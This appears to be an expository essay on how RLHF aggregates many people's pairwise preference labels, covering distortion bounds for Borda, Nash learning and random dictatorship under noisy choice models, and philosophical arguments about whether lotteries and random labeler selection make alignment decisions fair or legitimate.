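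If one person answered the same questions many times, independently each time, a developer could work out that person's utilities, apart from an added constant. But the labels come from many people, and the developer sees only averages. If the probability of choosing a response rose in a straight line with the utility gap, those averages would still show which response had the highest average utility. The logistic curve, however, flattens out as the gap grows. At η = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 moves a person's choice probability 12 percentage points away from 50%, and a gap of 1 moves it 49 points, so a preference ten times as strong has only about four times the effect on the vote.

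### Two straight lines

Gölz and colleagues limit the damage from this curvature by placing the curve between two straight lines. For a utility gap t between 0 and 1,

t · (σ(η) − 1/2) ≤ σ(ηt) − 1/2 ≤ t · η/4

The upper line is the tangent at zero, where the curve is steepest, and the lower line joins the two ends of the curve. At η = 5 their slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. Applying the upper line to people who prefer y and the lower line to people who prefer z, then averaging over the population, gives

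P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(y) − (σ(η) − 1/2) · U(z)

where U is average utility. If y wins at least half the votes against z, the left side is at least zero, so U(z) is at most K times U(y), where K is the ratio of the two slopes:

K = (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

At η = 5, a response that wins a pairwise vote therefore has at least 1/2.53 of the loser's average utility. The same argument applies to lotteries because the inequality is linear in both utilities. A maximal lottery, the target of Nash learning, gets at least half the votes on average against any other lottery. This includes the lottery with the highest average utility, so the maximal lottery's distortion is at most K.

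No method can guarantee less than K from one comparison per person when there are many responses. Suppose η is 5 and 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and each other response at 0.02. The small group picks the special response 99.3% of the time and everyone else picks it 47.5% of the time, which averages to 50% across the population. Every vote is then tied, so the labels don't show which response is special. With m responses, any rule the developer uses must give at least one of them a probability of winning of at most 1/m, and that one could be the special response. Yet the special response's average utility is 2.53 times that of any other.

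Two answers from the same person could reveal the special response. If people's errors are independent, 26% of people would choose it in both of two comparisons, while only 25% would choose any particular other response both times. But the same lower bound applies to every rule that gives at most 1/m probability to a response that loses all its pairwise votes, including the Borda rule and maximal lotteries.

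### Borda gains a guarantee for any number of responses

When choices are noisy, Borda's distortion has a finite bound that holds for any number of responses, whereas with exact rankings and utilities that sum to one, it is unbounded even with only a few responses. Gölz and colleagues applied the two lines twice to prove that the distortion is at most K². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the bound to 2K for higher values of η.

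Let w be the average utility of the Borda winner, b that of the best response, and c the average over all the other responses. If the winner gets at least half the votes against the best response, then b ≤ K · w. Otherwise, the winner must get at least half the votes on average against the others, which gives K · w ≥ c. It must also do at least as well against them as the best response does. Compared with a response worth nothing to anyone, the winner gains at most (η/4) · w in average vote share, while the best response gains at least (σ(η) − 1/2) · (b − c). This gives K · w ≥ b − c. Adding the two inequalities gives 2K · w ≥ b, so the best response has at most 2K times the winner's average utility.

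The table gives the guarantees at four levels of precision. For Borda, it shows the range from the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues to the smaller of the two upper bounds. The smaller upper bound is K² when η is below about 3.8 and 2K when η is above that.

| Choice precision η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of a maximal lottery | Distortion of Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
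| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.00 |

These figures hold for any number of responses, although the lower bounds for Borda apply only when there are at least three. At η = 5, a reward model with a very strong tilt returns a response with at least about a fifth of the best achievable average utility, even with a million responses to choose from.

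Borda does worse than a maximal lottery because it gives little weight to rare comparisons. The lower bound at η = 5 comes from an example with three responses, a, b and c, where b makes up almost the whole pool. In one version, 4.8% of people value a, b and c at 0.58, 1 and 0, and 3.8% value them at 1, 0 and 0.02. Everyone else values c at slightly more than 0.02 and a and b at 0. Response c narrowly beats b, and a ties with b, so c has the highest Borda score. But a beats c by about 52% to 48%, and its average utility is about 3.5 times as high. A maximal lottery chooses a because it counts the vote between a and c in full, however rarely they are compared.

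The same problem affects leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between pairs of anonymous responses. Gölz and colleagues point out that their bounds for Borda apply to the top-ranked language model. At η = 5, that model could in theory have less than a third of another model's average utility.

Randomizing still helps a little. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule using only vote shares rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625η when η is large, compared with 0.5η for a maximal lottery. Copeland's rule, which training on majority labels approximates, has the same upper bound of 2K that they prove for Borda.

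### When the policy must stay close to its starting point

These guarantees assume that training can move all the probability to the highest-scoring response. But developers usually keep the policy close to its starting distribution. Gölz and colleagues show that standard training can then produce a policy that is exponentially worse, as η grows, than the best policy within the same distance of the starting distribution.

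In their construction, most people want response c and slightly like response a, while a tiny minority loves response b. The utilities at η = 10 are as follows.

| Group | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.955% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.045% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

Suppose c and near-copies of it make up 99.95% of the training pool. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Response b beats c in 0.050% of comparisons because its supporters like it strongly. Response a beats c in 0.035% because the majority's mild liking for a rarely leads them to choose it over c. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though a would win 73% of the votes in a direct comparison.

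This mistake matters because the policy cannot move far enough to favor c, which has the highest score. The starting policy returns a and b equally often and almost never c, so within the permitted distance training can mainly shift probability between a and b. Training favors b, whose average utility is about 1/220 of a's. In this construction, the ratio of a's average utility to b's grows as e^η/(10η), from about 3 at η = 5 to about 22,000 at η = 15. Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO is equivalent to standard training in their model, so it has the same weakness.

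*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the training pool and the starting policy. It analyzes standard training with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned rewards can be. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the pool and its probability under the starting policy. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime, the distortion grows in proportion to η · B, apart from logarithmic factors. If the pool and the starting policy match, it grows only in proportion to η, as it does for the best possible method.

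The logarithm keeps B small in many plausible cases. A response that is 20 times as common in the pool as under the starting policy has a log ratio of only about 3. The exponential example needs a far larger mismatch. Gölz and colleagues, in their full proof, give c a starting probability below exp(−2e^η), which is less than one in 10^128 at η = 5. The log ratio is then exponential in η, so the two results are compatible. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

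Developers can keep the mismatch small by sampling the responses to be labeled from the model they are about to fine-tune. Reusing a preference dataset with responses from other models could make the mismatch much larger.

A different problem arises if the developer does not draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. Three equal groups all value the first response at 1/3. At η = 5, one group values the second response at 0 and the other two value it at 0.488. The first group picks the second response over the first 16% of the time, and the other two do so 68% of the time, so it wins with 50.9% of the vote even though average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325. If the step is repeated, each time with a new response that is worse for the group that likes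 the current one most, average utility falls to 0.305, then 0.265, and eventually towards zero.

If almost all comparisons are between neighbors in the chain, the fitted reward rises from each response to the next, and training selects the last one. The distortion grows without limit as the chain gets longer, even if the policy can move freely. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

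Nash learning avoids both failures. Its bound of K holds for any starting policy, any permitted distance from it, and any distribution of pairs that includes every pair. If the developer uses a penalty instead of a fixed distance, the guarantee covers only comparisons with policies no farther from the starting policy than the trained one. With a very strong penalty, the trained policy hardly moves, so the guarantee shows only that it does reasonably well among policies that also stay close to the starting policy.

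### Noise makes random dictatorship worse

Random dictatorship does not improve as Borda does. Alipour and Goyal use the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person's chance of putting a response first is proportional to exp(η · u). They prove that the distortion of random dictatorship is at most m · e^η and that, as choices become very precise, it is at least about m. In their lower-bound example, many small groups each have a different favorite, and everyone values one shared alternative almost as highly. The lottery usually returns one group's favorite, which is worthless to all the others.

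The problem also appears at moderate precision. Suppose there are 100 responses and 99 equal groups. Each group values its own favorite at 1, a shared response at 0.35 and everything else at 0. The shared response has an average utility of 0.35, compared with about 0.01 for any other. At η = 5, random dictatorship returns the shared response 2.3% of the time, and the ratio of that response's average utility to random dictatorship's expected average utility is about 20. At the same η, Borda guarantees a ratio of at most 5.07 in every population. Random dictatorship has a ratio of about 6 in a similar example with 20 responses, where the shared response is worth 0.45.

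Noise alone can make the ratio grow with m. If everyone values one response at 1 and the rest at 0, random dictatorship returns the good response with probability e^η / (e^η + m − 1). At η = 5, this is 60% with 100 responses but only 13% with 1,000. Each bad response has a small chance of coming first by mistake, and these chances add up. Borda compares responses across all the votes, so the mistakes average out.

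The distance model shows a similar change. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, let a person's choice depend on the ratio of the distances to the two responses. Someone prefers y to z with probability

1 / (1 + (d(y)/d(z))^θ)

where d is the person's distance from a response and θ plays the role of precision. At θ = 2, a person who is twice as far from z as from y picks y 80% of the time. At this precision, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, compared with 5 for exact rankings, and Borda's has a limit that does not depend on m. The distortion of random dictatorship is at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2, or 6 with 101 responses, whereas with exact rankings it never exceeds 3.

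Borda's advantage is less certain when choices are less noisy. For θ above 2, its distortion grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ), while the lower bound for random dictatorship grows in proportion to m^(1/θ). Borda therefore has the better guarantee when there are many responses and θ is below 3. Above 3, Goyal and Sarmasarkar's bounds do not show which rule is better. Plurality Veto has the best possible guarantee among deterministic rules for exact rankings, but with noisy choices it also gets worse as m grows, because it relies on people's first and last choices.

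### Unbounded loss with only two options

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship has unbounded distortion in their model of two-option queries with linear utilities, even if people make no mistakes. They measure welfare as the gain over choosing by coin flip.

The ratio can grow large when the vote is close. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first response, 49% prefer the second, and everyone feels equally strongly. Always returning the first response raises its probability from 50% to 100%, while random dictatorship raises it only to 51%, which achieves one fiftieth of the possible gain. As the vote approaches an even split, the ratio grows without limit. If choices are precise and everyone labels the same share of each query, the ratio also grows without limit for a single model that samples at its fitted probabilities, because the model gives people the same expected welfare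 as random dictatorship.

This ratio depends on what counts as zero utility. If everyone values the response they prefer at 1 and the other at 0, always returning the first response gives an average utility of 0.51, and the lottery gives 0.5002, so the ratio is only 1.02. Even measured against coin flips, the losses that Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated from their four datasets correspond to ratios of 1.19 to 1.72, much lower than the worst case.

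### The assumptions behind the two pictures

| Model of preferences and choices | Distortion of Borda | Distortion of random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, exact rankings | 2m − 1 | Below 3 |
| Distances, noisy choices with θ = 2 | Bounded for all m | At least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Utilities that sum to 1, exact rankings | No finite bound | Grows in proportion to m^1.5 |
| Utilities from 0 to 1, noisy choices with η = 5 | At most 5.07 for all m | Grows in proportion to m |

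Random dictatorship does much better when utilities behave like distances. In the distance model, two people who are both close to one response cannot disagree much about any other, so if everyone likes a shared response, each group's favorite must be tolerable to the other groups. With general utilities, people can agree about the shared response and still find one another's favorites worthless, which is why the lottery does so badly with 99 groups.

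Borda's performance depends on whether people are less consistent when they care less. The worst cases for exact rankings rely on people who are almost indifferent but always vote the same way. In the noisy models, these people's votes split nearly evenly and have little effect on the vote share. This protection weakens as choices become less noisy. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, η is about 4.6, which gives Nash learning a bound of 2.34. At η = 100, that bound would be 50, and Borda's would be 100.

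The bounds also depend on the zero point of the utility scale. As Alipour and Goyal point out, people in these models choose based on differences in utility, whereas distortion is a ratio of utilities. If everyone values one response at 0.01 and another at 0, the second still gets nearly 49% of the votes at η = 5. Choosing it gives infinite distortion, even though each person loses only 0.01 in utility.

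Finally, the models give everyone the same choice precision. If people differ in how carefully they answer, consistency no longer measures strength of feeling. Suppose two equally large groups prefer opposite responses, each by a utility gap of 0.5. The second group is in a hurry, so its η is 1, while the first group's is 5. The careful group picks its preferred response 92% of the time and the hurried group 62% of the time, so the careful group's choice wins the vote by 65% to 35%. Asking the same people again could show how consistent each group is, but not whether the less consistent group cares less or is just in a hurry.

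## Is an equal chance of being asked a fair chance of prevailing?

Random labeling gives everyone in the pool the same chance of being asked about each comparison. Training preserves their equal weight in the vote share, within limits, but doesn't by itself give them equal chances of getting their way.

Only people in the annotator pool have an equal chance of being asked. Coyne notes that OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when it selected labelers for InstructGPT. Suppose the researchers side with a 60% majority of applicants on a set of contested questions, and all the applicants agree with the researchers about everything else. If more than a quarter of the screening test came from that set, the other 40% of applicants would fall below the cutoff. Each remaining applicant would then have an equal chance of being asked, in a pool where everyone agrees with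 the researchers.

The loss gives every label in the pool equal weight, no matter who gave it. But the developer decides which pairs of responses appear, and a disagreement about rarely shown responses has little effect on the scores. Equal weight doesn't guarantee influence either. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, imagines nine people with one vote each, five of whom always vote together. Under majority rule, the other four never affect the result. In a reward model, those four would affect the score gap, which would be only 0.22. But with an even starting policy and a tilt strength of 30, users would still get the five's choice 99.9% of the time.

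Saunders mainly discusses lottery voting, also known as random dictatorship, in which everyone votes for their favorite option and the organizers draw one vote at random to decide the outcome. He points out that this gives each voter an equal chance of being decisive, but not an equal chance of getting their way, because an option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes. On a 60–40 question, members of the majority get their way 60% of the time and members of the minority 40%. To make these chances equal, a developer would have to ignore the labels and flip a coin.

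### The same disagreement on 1,000 prompts

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two possible responses each, and the same 60% of people disagree with the other 40% on every prompt. The table shows how many prompts are decided in the minority's favor under different rules.

| Rule | Minority's expected wins | Standard deviation | Chance that the minority wins nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random person for each prompt | 400 | 15 | Practically zero |
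| One random person for the whole model | 400 | 490 | 60% |
| Higher vote share always wins | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Coin flip for each prompt | 500 | 16 | Practically zero |
| Fitted policy, even start, tilt strength 10 | 17 | 4 | Practically zero |

Drawing one person for the whole model is as fair ex ante (judged by people's chances before the draw) as drawing a new person for each prompt. Under both rules, the minority gets its way on an average of 400 of the 1,000 prompts, and the majority on 600. The rules differ greatly ex post (judged by what people actually get). New draws almost always give the minority between 350 and 450 prompts, whereas a single draw gives it either all 1,000 or none.

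*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats the two kinds of draw as equivalent because they have the same average impact, and in its framework average impact also determines whether anyone can gain by lying. This is a reasonable way to study incentives, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should prefer 400 wins for the minority or a 40% chance of 1,000 wins.

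Even when everyone has the same chance of being asked, the effect of random labeling depends on whether the model memorizes the labels or pools them. If it memorizes one label for each prompt, the minority wins about 400 prompts, and they are the same 400 for every user. If it pools all 1,000 labels into one score, the chance that the minority provided most of them is less than one in a billion.

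### Diamond's coin flip

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether chances matter in themselves. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) defended measuring social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities. His argument assumes that individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. On this view, a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes.

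*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) objects to Harsanyi's assumptions with an example that *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, whom we can call Ann and Bob. It can give the good to Ann or flip a coin to decide who gets it. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that flipping the coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

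This objection concerns ties, so it gives a 40% minority only limited support. In a population of 100 where getting one's way is always worth 1, siding with the majority produces a total of 60 per prompt, while drawing a random person produces an average of 52. The two responses are not equally good by Harsanyi's measure, so Diamond's example doesn't apply. If members of the minority cared one and a half times as much as members of the majority, the totals would be equal and Diamond's argument would favor a coin flip. We can't tell from comparison labels whether the minority cares that much more.

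Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's sum with a measure that can reward randomization. In the symmetric version that they give as an example, social welfare rises and falls with

μ² − κ · variance

where μ is the average of people's expected utilities, the variance measures how much those expected utilities differ between people, and κ is at most 1/(n − 1) for n people. A lottery can raise welfare by making people's prospects more equal. But for 100 people κ is at most 1/99, and a lottery on a 60–40 split would raise welfare only if κ were above 1/4. Even on a 51–49 split, this measure is highest when the majority wins for certain. A defender of lotteries between unequal groups therefore needs a stronger principle than Diamond's.

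### Does an earlier draw count?

In a 1975 reply, which Epstein and Segal discuss at length, Harsanyi raised two problems for Diamond. First, if a coin flip makes the allocation fairer, the government should apparently flip again after Ann wins, and keep flipping, so that nobody ever gets the good. Second, if chance makes an allocation fair, the accidents of birth and personal history have already provided it.

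Epstein and Segal answer that the coin flip changes people's claims. Once Ann has won, Bob has had his chance, and the two no longer have equal rights to the good. In their model, a person who would have done well if the draw had gone differently gets less weight afterwards, so society doesn't want to flip again.

Their answer gives a test for a draw made during data collection. An early draw can count only through the prospects it gave people. If one memorized label decides the outcome for a prompt, members of the minority had a 40% chance of getting their way when the developer drew the labeler, and the developer can reasonably say that they have had their chance. If the model has pooled 1,000 labels, nearly every other draw of labelers would have led to the same result, so the minority never had a realistic chance.

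A developer could use Harsanyi's point about nature as another defense of averaging, arguing that everyone had a 40% chance of being born into the minority, so birth was already a lottery. Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can make an artificial one unnecessary. For instance, they agree with Harsanyi that randomly reassigning people's genes would be no fairer than leaving them as they are, because before birth everyone could have received any set.

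It is less clear that people's opinions come from a fair draw. Their views on contested questions depend partly on family, schooling and wealth. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that a lottery is fair because it gives people an equal chance, which stands in for their equal claim to the good. He adds that this can be a reason to prefer an artificial lottery when people suspect the natural one is biased.

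### Lotteries as partial satisfaction

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness concerns how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another. When claims are equal but the good cannot be divided, he holds that a lottery gives each claim some surrogate satisfaction. On Lazenby's (2014) reading of this view, the fairness gained from a lottery can sometimes outweigh fairness in the outcome. Lazenby argues instead that the fairness of a lottery should count only after fairness in the outcome.

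With 1,000 prompts, a developer who knew which side each person was on could assign exactly 400 to the minority without drawing anyone at random. If fairness in outcome means shares in proportion to numbers, Lazenby's ordering ranks this schedule above drawing one person for the whole model, which gives one side everything. A lottery would be useful only for choosing which 400 prompts the minority gets. If a lottery can outweigh fairness in outcome, as Broome believes, there is still some reason to favor the single draw.

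With only one prompt, no such schedule is possible. But text is easier to divide than a kidney or a place at a school. A response can explain both positions, giving each side part of what it wants. That may be a fairer outcome than giving each side a chance of complete victory.

*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that people with equal claims get perfect fairness if they all receive the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Oddly, if neither side wants a refusal, a model that refuses every contested question is perfectly fair to both by this standard. Broome can still object to the refusals on other grounds, since he thinks the reasons for satisfying claims are separate from fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, argues that fairness itself requires that people's claims be met and is not just a matter of relative satisfaction.

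A draw made during data collection fits Broome's account only if it includes the right people's claims. A user outside the pool of labelers had no claim in the draw. Labelers in the pool were competing for the chance to answer a question, and winning that chance is the same as getting the response they want only if a single label decides the response.

### Lottery voting and its critics

Saunders argues for lotteries between unequal groups on grounds that don't depend on a tie. He accepts that majority rule is fair when people are in the majority on some votes and the minority on others. But members of a permanent minority know before every vote that they will lose. He compares asking them to accept the result to asking them to settle a disagreement with a biased coin.

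Saunders's example is a society in which three quarters of the people care about costs and one quarter care about beauty and the environment. The society faces four decisions that trade these concerns against each other. Majority rule gives all four to the cost-conscious group. Coin flips would give each group two on average, which he also considers unfair because one group is three times as large. Lottery voting gives the smaller group one decision on average.

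With so few decisions, the smaller group still has a 32% chance of winning none. Saunders acknowledges that lottery voting makes proportional outcomes likely over many decisions but doesn't guarantee them. This makes the argument stronger for a language model than for a small committee. Drawing a new person for each of 1,000 prompts comes close to proportional outcomes, but drawing one person for the whole model does not.

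Saunders describes three proposals for a similar choice, in which a rescuer can save either one person or five others. John Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance of survival. T. M. Scanlon would save the five, because a coin flip gives no weight to the presence of the additional people. Other philosophers would hold a weighted lottery, with each group's chance proportional to its size. Saunders thinks weighted lotteries are more reasonable in politics than in rescues, because neither option in a vote need be worse overall, and because voters want both to win and to have their views count.

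This argument applies to a draw that picks the decisive vote, but random labeling draws people at a different stage. In *Combining Lotteries and Voting* (2011), Saunders compares his proposal with Claudio López-Guerra's, which would use a lottery to decide who may vote. López-Guerra holds that democracy doesn't need universal suffrage if everyone has a chance of being enfranchised, while Saunders holds that it doesn't need majority rule if everyone has a chance of getting their way.

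Random labeling followed by standard training is close to López-Guerra's scheme, since both select voters by lot and then combine their votes. It has whatever fairness comes from an equal chance of taking part. To get the fairness of lottery voting, the developer would need to draw again after the vote. Saunders notes that one could combine the proposals by selecting a panel at random and then letting one randomly chosen member decide. Methods that draw a person or a reward function at deployment do something similar.

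The name "lottery voting" comes from Amar (1984), who proposed the method for electing representatives. Across many districts, random draws would give a scattered minority roughly its share of seats. Amar adds that lottery voting reduces the need for judges to decide which minorities deserve protection. His examples include libertarians and socialists, whom courts seldom regard as vulnerable groups. This advantage would matter to a developer too, because people may divide over a model's answers in ways that no demographic category captures. But Amar grants that majority rule is especially appealing where there is true pluralism.

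Critics can reply that large groups often make better decisions than individuals. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a randomly drawn member. For factual questions, this is a strong reason to combine labels. Saunders answers that political choices often have no single best option, as when two policies produce the same total benefit but favor different groups. In such cases, averaging labels doesn't correct errors, and the remaining question is whose interests come first.

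### What averaging gives and takes

Averaging gives more consistent advice than drawing a new person for each prompt. The developer can also tell the losing side that more people preferred the other response, whereas after a random draw the only explanation is that someone else was picked.

Choosing the Borda winner also favors compromises. In the running example, the Borda winner, B, is nobody's last choice. Random dictatorship gives people their last choice 40.5% of the time on average, but it also gives them their favorite 36.5% of the time, compared with 20% if the model always returns B.

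Another advantage is protection from extreme draws. Suppose one person in 100 wants a harmful response to a certain kind of request and everyone else wants a safe one. Drawing a new person for each of 1,000 such requests produces the harmful response about ten times, while drawing one person for the whole model carries a 1% risk of producing it all 1,000 times. But averaging the labels doesn't by itself prevent harmful responses. If the starting policy gives both responses equal probability, a model with a tilt strength of 1 returns the harmful one 1% of the time, and a tilt strength of 2 lowers this to about 0.01%.

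Developers could instead remove unacceptable responses before holding a lottery. Saunders would similarly exclude the policies of groups such as the Ku Klux Klan because they are unjust, not because few people support them. If developers can screen responses reliably, the risk of drawing an extreme one is no longer a good reason to prefer averaging.

The main objection to averaging is that vote shares don't show whether the same people keep losing. The table shows how many times each person gets their way in two populations of 100 people, both divided 60–40 on each of 1,000 prompts.

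| Minority | Higher vote share always wins | New random person for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same 40 people every time | Majority members 1,000, minority members 0 | Majority members 600, minority members 400 |
| A random 40 people each time | Everyone about 600 | Everyone about 520 |

If the minority keeps changing, the lottery makes everybody worse off. If the minority is permanent, the lottery lowers the average by the same 80 prompts but keeps 40 people from losing every time. The two populations have identical vote shares, so a reward model with a free score for each response would be identical for both. A developer could tell them apart by checking whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority, but the standard loss does not depend on who gave each label.

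Labelers cannot easily correct this themselves. Saunders points out that even if everyone in a majority thinks the minority should sometimes win, they have no way to coordinate their votes to make that happen. A labeler who sees one pair at a time has even less information, because they don't know how others voted or which side prevailed on other prompts.

Compromise can also produce bland responses, which Halpern and colleagues report as a complaint about the Borda count. Someone who asks for one piece of advice may welcome a response that few people object to. But if the model always returns B in the running example, 80 of the 100 people never see their favorite response, however many times they ask.

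### When does random selection make a decision legitimate?

Whether the 40% have any complaint depends on what their labels are for. Coyne describes three roles for annotators. Two were described earlier: extending the designers' judgment and exercising authority on behalf of a population. The third is providing evidence, either about facts or about a community's views, and each kind of evidence calls for different annotators.

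| Role of annotators | Who should answer | How to treat a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Mostly as noise |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | The majority may be more likely to be right |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The split is part of the finding |
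| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample | As fairness and legitimacy require |

Random selection is meant to make the decision legitimate only in the last case, where annotators have authority. A poll also needs a good sample, but only for accuracy, and the designers remain free to disregard what people want. An annotator with authority gives designers a reason to act even if they disagree. Coyne recommends this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a position or refuse to answer, and recommends that designers use their own judgment for matters of style.

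Coyne argues that being an annotator doesn't by itself give anyone authority. To have it, the annotators must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the organization must consent to be bound by their answers, which it seldom does explicitly. He compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature." He finds it easier to accept that a randomly chosen group has authority over other people than that a randomly chosen individual does.

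This view supports random labeling in a way that the arguments for lottery voting do not. A legislature doesn't have to be selected again for every question, so a single draw during data collection is enough. If authority belongs to the group, combining its members' answers makes more sense than letting one of them decide. Someone on the losing side can accept the result because the panel was representative, as people accept laws they voted against.

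The comparison doesn't determine how the panel should combine its answers. Coyne calls majority rule the default for settling disagreements, particularly when there are many votes and people who lose one can win another. A permanent minority can't expect to win later votes, so he suggests that giving some groups extra weight may be appropriate when annotators have authority. He also warns of majoritarian collapse, in which designers ignore minority preferences they have an ethical duty to consider.

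Coyne attributes this collapse partly to a mismatch between the annotators' supposed role and how designers treat them. Designers may recruit people to represent the public, then remove those who disagree too often or average away their answers as noise. Unclear instructions worsen the problem. If designers ask only which response is more helpful or less harmful, some labelers may guess at company policy while others report their own views, and the resulting vote share measures neither.

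Developers also keep a great deal of control after the draw, because they choose the pool, the pairs and the tilt strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that standard RLHF already weights people by who enters the labeling pool, although nobody has to state or defend those weights. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering," in which a company presents its model as the work of independent annotators while its own designers keep most of the control. A developer who cites random assignment as proof that the public chose the model's answers risks doing this.
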